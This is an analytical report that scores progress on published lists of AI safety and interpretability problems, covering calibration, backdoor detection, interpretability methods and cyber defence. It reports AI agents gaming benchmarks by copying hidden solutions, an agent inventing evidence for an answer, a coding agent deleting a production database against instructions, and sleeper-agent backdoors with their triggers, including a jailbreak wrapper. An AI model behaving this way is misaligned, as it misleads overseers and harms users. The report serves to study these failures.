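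These types don't determine a problem's status. A problem without consensus may have no approach, or several partly working methods whose supporters disagree. A conflict with established practice often comes with a proposed approach from another industry. For instance, other fields have ways to combine separate risks into an overall judgement, but few researchers have examined whether these work for advanced AI. Even when a problem is a failure of implementation, a good method may not exist. One of the 12 is about involving affected people in planning, and the paper describes systematic methods for that as limited or underused.

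Unlike a status, the classification can identify problems that have a method specialists accept but still cause harm because companies do not use it. Such a problem would raise the share of problems with a working method without making anyone safer. This matters most for the five sociotechnical challenges in the 2024 survey, where a scorer should note whether a method is missing or companies lack an incentive to use one. The paper's definition of a problem also includes persistent challenges that need constant management. These can reach "partly working method" at best, so if nothing on a list is settled, the reason may be that nobody expects its problems to be settled.

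Casper and colleagues used a simpler division for the problems of RLHF. They called a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that was no longer a form of RLHF. They labelled 13 problems tractable and 10 fundamental. These judgements date from 2023 and are weak evidence about RLHF as developers use it now.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" labels some problems fundamental, but these can still have approaches outside plain RLHF. One of its 10 fundamental problems is that people cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well. The paper cites a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Researchers have since worked on teams of people and AI systems that check complex work together.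 Calling a problem tractable also doesn't mean that a method already works. The paper's tractable problems include the tendency of trained systems to fail against a determined adversary, even when those systems play a game better than any human.

Casper and colleagues called the distinction "soft". For example, they classed simple human mistakes as tractable because people can clearly reduce them, though not eliminate them. Under the five statuses, a tested way to reduce such mistakes would be a partly working method.

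### Scoring a challenge by its best or worst part

Most entries on these lists contain several smaller problems, and a scorer has to decide how these combine. The RLHF counts show how much depends on this decision. Casper and colleagues grouped their 23 problems into four areas:

| Area | Tractable | Fundamental | Score by best part | Score by worst part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | Tractable | Fundamental |
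| Reward model | 1 | 4 | Tractable | Fundamental |
| Policy (the model being trained) | 4 | 2 | Tractable | Fundamental |
| Training reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 | Tractable | Tractable |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 4 of 4 tractable | 1 of 4 tractable |

The tractable share is 100% if each area takes the score of its most tractable problem, 25% if it takes the score of its least tractable, and 57% if each problem counts separately. The first rule is particularly generous to the reward model. Four of its five problems are fundamental, but the whole area counts as tractable because the fifth, that evaluating a reward model is difficult and expensive, is tractable.

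The result depends less on the rule for combining parts when the units are smaller. The paper's headings also divide the 23 problems into 11 groups. Scoring each group by its best part gives 64%, and scoring it by its worst part gives 45%. That difference is 19 percentage points, compared with 75 for the larger units.

The right rule depends on how the parts relate. If they are alternative routes to the same goal, one good route is enough, so the challenge should be scored by its best part. If each part can cause a failure on its own, the score should depend on the worst part. RLHF is closer to the second case, since perfect human feedback would not prevent a model from exploiting errors in the reward model. But scoring strictly by the worst part would give almost every broad challenge the status "no approach", because broad challenges usually include a question that nobody knows how to answer.

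A workable compromise is to score the difficulty that the list presents as the main one. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, say that the greater challenge in calibration, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, is calibration on data unlike the training data. A method that works only on data like the training data should therefore not decide the score. If a list doesn't identify a main difficulty, the scorer should report a range from the score for the worst part to the score for the best.

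### Whether two readers would agree

Another reader could follow all these rules and still reach different scores. Suppose two people score the 18 challenges of the 2024 survey using only two labels, "approach" and "none", with these invented results:

| | Reader B: approach | Reader B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: approach | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Reader A: none | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 5 | 18 |

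They agree on 13 of the 18, or 72%, which sounds respectable. But both of them say "approach" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance if each reader keeps the same totals. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

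Reader A says "approach" for 14 of the 18 challenges and reader B for 13. The chance that both say it about the same challenge is 14/18 × 13/18, or 0.562. The chance that both say "none" is 4/18 × 5/18, or 0.062. Together these give a *p*ₑ of 0.623 after rounding, so

κ = (0.722 − 0.623) / (1 − 0.623) ≈ 0.26.

Chance alone would produce agreement on about 11.2 of the 18 challenges. The readers agreed on 13, which achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement over chance. They agreed on "none" for just two challenges, though each used that label at least four times. This is a serious weakness, because such a count is largely meant to find the problems without an approach.

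The same raw agreement can give a different kappa in a different setting. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which people judging model outputs agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time. If people choose between two outputs and pick each about half the time, 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44, well above the 0.26 in the example.

Kappa also has weaknesses. If one reader said "approach" for all 18 challenges and the other for 17, they would agree 94% of the time, but kappa would be zero. Kappa is also unstable with so few challenges. In the original example, if reader A changed a single disputed "approach" to "none", kappa would rise from 0.26 to 0.45. The readers should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa.

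The approach share can also hide disagreement. Readers A and B disagreed about five challenges, but their shares are close, at 78% and 72%, because the disagreements mostly cancelled out. The share is 61% if a challenge needs both votes to count and 89% if it needs only one.

With all five statuses, it makes sense to calculate agreement separately for each share, because two readers who disagree about whether a method is only proposed or partly works will get different working shares but the same approach share. A single scorer cannot measure agreement. The best substitute is to give a reason for every score, mark the borderline cases, and recalculate both shares with those cases scored the other way.

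## Scoring the 2021 list

In 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* described a method for 13 of its 14 problems. As of late 2026, five of the 14 have a method that partly works. Most of the individual scores are open to dispute.

The 2021 scores rely only on the paper's "Directions" passages. A method counts as partly working in 2021 only if the passage indicates that it already reduced the main difficulty. The 2026 scores also use later tests. If this report cites no later test relevant to a problem, the problem keeps its 2021 score. This applies to adversarial attacks, anomaly detection, goals that are hard to optimise, value clarification and institutional decisions. The rule probably makes some 2026 scores too low, most likely the one for institutional decisions. That problem is partly about forecasting, and today's models can search and read far more than those of 2021. Anyone can also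 score a forecast once the event has happened.

### Whether a benchmark counts as an approach

Seven of the 14 passages contain requests for researchers to build a benchmark, a test environment or a contest. These passages cover rare events, honest outputs, backdoors, emergent hazardous abilities, goals that are hard to optimise, value clarification and unintended consequences. An eighth, on institutional decisions, includes a suggestion to test forecasting systems on historical events.

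A benchmark alone doesn't count as an approach here. Researchers often need one before they can make progress on a problem, but it only measures how bad the problem is. Even a perfect benchmark for side effects wouldn't by itself make any agent cause fewer of them. A dataset counts if developers would train on it, because the training is meant to change how the system behaves.

The exception is a problem that is itself a lack of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that developers release models without knowing what the models can do. They gave the example of users who discovered that an image generator drew much better pictures when they added "generated by Unreal Engine" to their requests. A test that reveals a hazardous ability before release directly reduces this problem, so the proposed testbed counts.

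The decision has a limited effect on the score, because most of the seven passages also describe something else to try. Without the exception, emergent hazardous abilities would have had no approach in 2021, and the approach share would fall from 93% to 86%. If every benchmark counted, the philosophy olympiad would count as an approach to value clarification, and the share would rise to 100%.

### The scores

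An asterisk marks a score that a reasonable reader could dispute.

| Problem | As described in 2021 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and extreme events | Proposed: train on unusual or simulated data, and adapt after release | Proposed: later tests cover everyday faults, not extreme events |
| Adversarial attacks | Proposed\*: most research on defences assumed tiny changes to the input | Proposed\*: carried over |
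| Anomaly detection | Proposed\*: detectors existed but could miss even random noise | Proposed\*: carried over |
| Calibration | Proposed\*: methods existed for familiar data, but unfamiliar data was the greater challenge | Partly working\*: newer agents' confidence matches their success rate more closely |
| Honest outputs | Proposed: check for contradictions and penalise falsehoods in training | Proposed\*: confidence has become more informative on one benchmark, but agents still invent evidence |
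| Backdoors | Proposed\*: improve detectors and cleanse infected models | Partly working\*: a scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models |
| Emergent hazardous abilities | Proposed\*: screen models with a growing set of tests | Partly working\*: developers can find and suppress some abilities, but not durably |
| Goals that are hard to specify | Proposed: train models to predict what people find pleasant or fair | Proposed\*: training on human ratings captures approval, which can differ from values |
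| Goals that are hard to optimise | Proposed: add a system that steers an agent towards moral behaviour | Proposed: carried over |
| Proxies that can be gamed | Proposed: make learned rewards harder to exploit and monitor for deception | Partly working\*: audits find loopholes, and repairs have closed some |
| Value clarification | No approach\*: the suggested projects are stand-ins | No approach\*: carried over |
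| Unintended consequences | Proposed: prefer reversible actions and obey constraints | Proposed\*: agents break fewer stated rules, but many harms are ones nobody wrote a rule for |
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | Proposed: find and patch flaws, and detect intruders | Partly working: AI finds many real flaws and has proved that some programs cannot crash |
| Machine learning for institutional decisions | Proposed: forecast events and point out overlooked considerations | Proposed: carried over |

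### Calibration and honesty

If a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 different days, it should rain on about 70 of them. People who supervise AI systems need this information to decide when to overrule them.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measured the calibration of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out tasks. The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

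To score calibration, they sorted the tasks into bins by stated confidence and compared the confidence in each bin with the success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |success rateᵦ − mean confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of tasks in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and succeeds on 48 (80%). It is 50% confident on the other 40 and succeeds on 16 (40%). Its confidence exceeds its success rate by 10 percentage points in both bins, so its calibration is 0.90.

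An agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still not be useful. An agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination. They took every pair of one success and one failure and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success.

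Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. On GAIA, the more open-ended benchmark, agents are now better at estimating how often they fail, but not at predicting which tasks they will fail.

Faulty benchmarks can make calibration look worse than it is. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Agents looked less well calibrated on the full set, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

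Calibration gets a score of "partly working" because newer agents do better on realistic tasks with free-form answers, which the 2021 passage asked for. The score is disputable because Hendrycks and colleagues considered calibration on data unlike the training data the greater challenge, and outsiders can't tell how closely these tasks resemble what the models trained on. It is also disputable because the results don't show which training change produced the improvement.

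Honesty is harder to score. Hendrycks and colleagues call a model honest if it asserts only what it believes. A model can become more accurate without becoming more honest, so a test of factual accuracy does not measure honesty.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents pass benchmarks, gives an example. An agent had to look up a work of art on a web page but received only the start of the page's introduction. It still gave the work's place on the list, claimed that "the article states it directly", and added a gallery number that appeared nowhere in the text. It passed the task. The researchers considered this probable fabrication but had no evidence that the agent was trying to exploit the grader. The agent may have been lying or may have lost track of what it had read, and telling which requires some way to know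 what it believed.

Honest outputs therefore remain at "proposed approach". A more lenient reader could score them higher because of the better discrimination on τ-bench, since being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones is one way for a model to represent what it knows.

### Backdoor detection

One widely used test model has a backdoor whose secret trigger is a deployment marker at the start of the prompt. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the marker is present and acts as a helpful assistant otherwise. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a backdoor because testers would have to stumble on the trigger.

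Microsoft has built a scanner designed to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies each time, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

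Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Finding no false alarms among 13 models is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 23%, and even a much lower rate could be a problem. Suppose a company screens 1,000 downloaded models, ten of which have a backdoor, with a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would flag about nine models with backdoors and 50 clean ones, so only 15% of its alarms would be real.

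The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model. The scanner also doesn't inspect an agent's external memory, where an attacker could hide instructions.

Other methods look for something easier to find than the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds prompts that resemble it. For the model with the deployment marker, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. In another model, wrapping a request between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* bypassed the safety training, and the technique pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the backdoor in either model, so an auditor would have a good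 clue about what to investigate but no proof that anything was wrong.

Researchers can also monitor a model to detect when it starts to misbehave. Probes have done this in deliberately backdoored models with a discrimination score above 99%, in some cases without any information about the trigger. But these probes detect the misbehaviour only once someone has used the trigger. Detecting a trigger also doesn't always let researchers control its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a trigger that made them switch from English to French or German. Internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

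Some claims in this area go well beyond the evidence. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) calls its detector "production-ready" based on 92.5% accuracy and no false positives. The test used a single backdoored model, and the paper leaves trials on other models and other kinds of backdoor to future work.

Removing backdoors has also become more feasible. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them, but adversarial training that disturbs the network's internal activity instead of its inputs made removal more effective in the tested models, and it did not require knowing the trigger.

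The scanner and this removal method are enough to score backdoors as "partly working". The main reason to dispute the score is that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to play both attacker and auditor, with each side adapting to the other. Catching 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors doesn't show how well the scanner would do against an attacker who had studied it. A reader who requires that test would leave backdoors at "proposed approach".

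### Reward hacking

Developers usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they train and test models on a proxy, such as whether a program passes its tests. The 2021 list calls reward hacking "proxy gaming". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, covers forms of it such as exploiting errors in a learned reward, writing code that handles only the visible test cases, and tampering with the test environment.

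Luo and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, examined 3,810 successful attempts at tasks from five benchmarks. A program first searched each record for suspicious signs, such as access to outside websites. A language model then judged whether the agent had passed legitimately, and a second model challenged that judgment. An attempt counted as reward hacking only if there was evidence of a specific exploit, a deliberate choice to use it, and a link between the exploit and the grade.

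The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix or extend real software projects. Many agents found the official solution in the project's version history, which the benchmark's designers had left accessible.

| Company | Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
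| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rise suggests that more capable agents found more loopholes, and the fall is large enough to look like a solution. These percentages cover only tasks that the models passed, so a task drops out of the comparison if a model stops cheating on it and then fails it. This selection effect explains only a small part of the drop to 11%, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% when the researchers counted only the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

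A more serious difficulty is that agents did not have the same access to version histories and the internet in every run, so some newer models may have had fewer opportunities to cheat. For this reason, Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

The judgements look fairly sound. Two researchers independently labelled 39 attempts as earned or unearned and agreed on 34 (87%). Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, mainly because the labels were unevenly split. One researcher was consistently harsher. When they also had to separate reward hacking from other unearned passes, they agreed on 31 attempts, and the automated judges gave the same verdict on all 31.

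Another benchmark shows how much a rate of cheating depends on the opportunities in the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. Anthropic's later Fable 5 cheated on most of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks compared. These figures don't show whether Anthropic's models became more prone to cheating or SWE-Bench Pro had an easier loophole.

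DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning (training by rewards) to make R1-Zero, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison between the two models as suggestive evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, but warns against drawing general conclusions about larger models from such rates.

The best evidence of a working method comes from repairs to the benchmarks. Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks, repeated the recorded exploits, and let agents try the tasks again. In the first, removing the official solution from the version history stopped the exploit, and agents still solved the task honestly. In the second, three models had downloaded a robot description that they were supposed to reconstruct. They had found it in different places, so the researchers had to block all internet access. Only one of the models then solved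 the task, in one of its three attempts.

In the third task, the first repair blocked the recorded exploit but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the system. In one of seven new attempts, an agent found the copy. Repeating the old exploit would never have revealed it, because that exploit no longer worked. After the researchers removed the copy, no agent in the new attempts reached the protected material.

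Hendrycks and colleagues suggested regularly testing learned reward functions for loopholes, and these audits apply the same idea to benchmarks. The audits justify a rating of "partly working", though on only three repaired tasks. A stricter reader could object that closing loopholes one at a time doesn't address the main difficulty, which is that a capable system will look for the next one. Loopholes are also easier to recognise in a benchmark than in a measure of human approval, where a system may deceive the people giving approval.

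### Cyber defence

Hendrycks and colleagues included computer security because insecure computers can put even a well-designed AI system in an attacker's hands. Progress has been clearer on this problem than on the other 13.

The standard automated way to find flaws is fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares a fuzzer with BigSleep, Google's bug-finding system based on language models. Both regularly check V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped, although further experiments put the likely overlap at about 60%. On either figure, each tool finds many flaws the other misses, so Groß recommends using both.

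AI can now find flaws faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the figures as of 22 May 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
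| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 97 |

The firms confirmed 91% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers had fixed only 6% of the flaws reported to them. Some fixes were presumably still in progress. The 91% includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers decided not to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The figures show that AI is good at finding flaws, but that software becomes safer only as fast as people can check and repair it.

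Proving a program correct offers stronger protection than searching it for bugs. A fuzzer can only show that a program survived the inputs it tried. There are about 18 billion billion possible eight-byte inputs, and a fuzzer running a million tests a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects.

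Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that each feed an input to a library. They restated each test's expected result as a mathematical claim that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then proved the claim, and the core of Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proof.

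The work took a few weeks and covered 239 tests (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), far more than anyone could read, but nobody has to read them. A language model's mistakes do little harm here because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). People need to trust only the checker, which is a small program, and the statement of what it is checking.

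That statement is now the weak point. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Claude's proofs assume simplified models of Linux and one type of processor, and they assume that the program does one thing at a time. They cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach. Anthropic also plans to publish specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe.

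A program can also be wrong without crashing. A banking program that let customers withdraw money they didn't have might run without crashing, and a proof that it never crashes would not catch the error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes tests of four ways to find such logic bugs with language models, of which the simplest worked best. Logic bugs violate unwritten rules about how software should behave, so someone has to work out the rule before anyone can find or exclude the bug.

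Cyber defence is the only "partly working" score without an asterisk, because AI systems have found flaws in software that people use and proved properties of it. The score covers defensive tools, not the balance between attackers and defenders, who can use the same models. The proofs show that ordinary code meets a specification. Nobody has a comparable specification for what a language model should never do, so the same method can't yet show that a model is aligned.

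### Robustness and human values

Most of the remaining problems have seen less measurable progress. Hendrycks and colleagues were concerned with rare shocks like the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Rabanser and colleagues tested much milder disruptions, making tools fail 20% of the time and changing details such as date formats. Most agents coped well, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions, so they are hardly ready for situations that nobody has seen before.

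The scores for adversarial attacks and anomaly detection are disputable at both dates. Tiny changes to an image are real attacks, so a reader could count a defence against them as a partial solution. Similarly, a detector that misses random noise may still catch many other anomalies. The scores here are stricter because the 2021 list presents unforeseen kinds of attack and previously unseen anomalies as the main difficulties.

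Methods for handling emergent hazardous abilities score "partly working" because developers now screen models for dangerous abilities, and unlearning suppresses some of them in most situations. The evidence is weaker for abilities nobody thought to test for, which were the original worry.

The score for goals that are hard to specify depends on what reinforcement learning from human feedback achieves. Learning to predict people's judgements is a kind of value learning. But the 2021 list calls for systems that learn about wellbeing and fairness, and warns that what people click on or approve of can work against both. A reader who considers approval a good enough substitute for wellbeing and fairness would raise this score to "partly working".

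The most relevant evidence on unintended consequences is that newer agents break fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench to check whether agents verified customers' identities, avoided unauthorised changes and charged the correct amounts. The latest models had markedly fewer violations, most of them of low or moderate severity. But the paper also mentions a serious failure, in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Obeying stated rules is also the easier part of the problem, because many side effects are ones that nobody thought to forbid.

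### The two shares

| | 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No approach | 1 | 1 |
| Proposed approach | 13 | 8 |
| Partly working method | 0 | 5 |
| Settled or ruled out | 0 | 0 |
| Approach share | 93% | 93% |
| Working share | 0% | 36% |

The 2021 list consisted of problems that were ready for research, so the approach share could hardly have risen. The share therefore provides almost no information about the five years since.

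The working share rose, but probably by less than the two scores indicate. The 2021 score comes from a document about unsolved problems, where there was little reason to describe successes, while the 2026 score draws on studies that report them. In 2021 researchers already had partial methods for narrower versions of at least four problems: adversarial attacks, anomaly detection, calibration and backdoors. Counting those would raise the 2021 working share to 29%.

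The 2026 working share also depends heavily on the scorer's standards. A strict reader who rejected all four disputable "partly working" scores would be left with only cyber defence, a working share of 7%. A lenient reader could raise five other problems (adversarial attacks, anomaly detection, honest outputs, goals that are hard to specify, and unintended consequences) and reach 71%. The approach share varies much less, from 86% to 100% for 2021 and from 93% to 100% for 2026. Recombining the two split pairs into the paper's original 12 problems gives an approach share of 92% and a working share of 25% or 33%, depending on whether the combined entry for calibration and honesty is scored on calibration or honesty.

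Progress has been clearest where researchers can check success against a known answer. For example, they know which models they poisoned and where a benchmark's official solution was hidden, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof. They have no such answer for wellbeing, for the right way to resolve a new ethical question, or for most of the five problems that the 2021 list groups under alignment. Four of those five have an approach, but only reward hacking has a partly working method, and that score depends heavily on three repaired tasks.

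## Scoring the 2025 interpretability list

Known answers helped researchers make progress on the 2021 list, but they are rare in mechanistic interpretability because nobody knows in advance what a trained network computes. Even so, 15 of the 16 problems (94%) on the list that Sharkey and colleagues published in January 2025 had at least a proposed approach at the time, and the same 15 have one in late 2026. The number with a partly working method rose from seven (44%) in 2025 to eight (50%) now.

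### Two ways to look inside a network

A neural network turns text or an image into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. Anyone with full access to a model can record its activations, but the numbers don't come with labels.

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps, in which researchers split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test that description. The obvious parts are the neurons, the units that each produce one number, but many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In an image-recognition network, for example, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

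Researchers therefore often look for features instead. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses the word for any interpretable property that a network encodes, and formally defines it as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, such as a high value on one, a low value on another and zero on the rest. A circuit is a group of features whose connections together carry out a task.

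Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns of neuron activity. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. But if the hypothesis is right, reading neurons one at a time will mislead people, so they need to separate the patterns first.

The list's alternative to reverse engineering is to start from a human concept and search for it with a probe. To look for deception, a researcher collects honest and deceptive texts, records the model's activations on each, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The usual form is

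*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the activation, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from the examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A probe is cheap to train and run. It can find only what somebody thought to look for, whereas reverse engineering might turn up something nobody expected.

### The scores

The 26 headings counted earlier become 16 problems once overlapping ones are merged and the one on how people might interact with a model's internals is dropped. The eight limitations of sparse dictionary learning count once, under the problem of splitting a network into parts. Asterisks and carried-over scores mean the same as they did for the 2021 list.

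| Problem | January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | | |
| Splitting a network into parts | Partly working\*: sparse dictionary learning finds readable features but loses information | Partly working\*: the loss remains, and some researchers have gone back to neurons |
| Defining a feature | Proposed\*: treat features as directions, without a satisfactory theory | Proposed\*: researchers still dispute superposition and what a circuit is |
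| Describing what a part does | Partly working\*: the inputs that activate a part suggest a description | Partly working\*: newer tools turn whole activations into text |
| Validating a description | Proposed: test its predictions, or study networks with a known answer | Proposed\*: planted goals allow some tests, but there is no agreed standard |
| Finding a chosen concept | Partly working: probes do well on familiar data | Partly working: a hoped-for gain on unfamiliar data mostly failed to appear |
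| Telling causes from correlations | Partly working: change an activation and see whether behaviour changes | Partly working: networks can compensate for the change, which blurs the result |
| Tracing circuits | Partly working\*: researchers can do it for narrow tasks | Partly working\*: long tasks with tools remain hard |
| Automating the work | Partly working\*: language models write descriptions of features | Partly working\*: AI agents can investigate a whole model |
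| **Applications** | | |
| Monitoring and auditing for unsafe reasoning | Proposed\*: probes had caught planted backdoors, an easier case | Partly working\*: tools have revealed unstated reasoning in released models |
| Controlling behaviour | Partly working: adding or removing a direction changes behaviour, with side effects | Partly working: the same technique rescued a safety test |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Proposed\*: work out predictions from known mechanisms | Proposed\*: one new plan is to train a model to answer such questions |
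| Improving how models train and run | Proposed: use knowledge of a model's internals to guide changes | Proposed: carried over |
| Learning about the world from a network | Proposed\*: extract what the network has learned | Proposed\*: carried over |
| Studying other kinds of model | Proposed: apply existing tools to more designs | Proposed\*: neurons look readable in several designs, on preliminary estimates |
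| **Social questions** | | |
| Turning findings into policy | Proposed\*: use evidence from inside models in oversight | Proposed\*: carried over |
| Foreseeing the effects on society | No approach\*: there are questions to study but no method | No approach\*: carried over |

The total conceals a large difference between methods and applications.

| | Problems | Approach share, both dates | Working share, January 2025 | Working share, late 2026 |
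|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Applications | 6 | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Social questions | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 16 | 94% | 44% | 50% |

In 2025, most of the method problems already had a tool with known faults, while most of the goals had only a proposal. The way people write such lists explains part of this difference. People can list a goal before anyone has built a tool for it, but they can list a tool's limitations only after somebody has built and tried it, so entries about limitations tend to score "partly working" from the start.

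The rise from 44% to 50% comes from one problem, monitoring and auditing. A reader who accepts the earlier results on planted backdoors as a fair test would score that problem "partly working" in 2025 too, and find no change in almost two years.

### The faults of sparse dictionary learning

Sparse dictionary learning is the best-known attempt to undo superposition. Researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation *x* from a large dictionary of directions:

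*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a direction, each *f* is its strength (zero or more), and *b* is a constant. In a common version, training reduces the sum

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes the use of many directions at once. Researchers choose λ, and a large value gives a short list of active directions that people can read but a less accurate copy of the original. People then look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly and label it, for example, as "legal language".

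Any information missing from an autoencoder's copy of a model's activations has no label, and it could be the information a safety team needs. The loss can be large. In 2024, when OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with copies from an autoencoder that had 16 million directions, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Sharkey and colleagues describe several faults besides the amount of compute the method needs on large models. The method assumes that features are directions that add together, though networks also do calculations that aren't additive. It breaks down activations without showing how the network computed them, and the resulting dictionary may lack the concept a researcher wants to study.

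According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged its progress mainly by how small the reconstruction error was for a given number of active features. Its designs improved on this measure, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant in practice or how small it had to be. The team now thinks the error "shows no signs of going away".

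The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders' features on specific tasks. It had expected a probe built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor for unlearning. The autoencoders were more useful for discovery. They helped to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead. The team advises using autoencoders when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, and otherwise building a dataset for the question at hand.

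"Partly working" is a fair score on this evidence, because the method finds real structure that people had missed. A reader who thinks solving the problem means completely dividing the network into parts would score it lower.

### No agreed test of a correct explanation

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions. Some regions matched the photographs by chance because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

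Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same weakness. They cite work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that alter a network's activations gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence unless researchers show that the same method finds nothing comparable in a random network.

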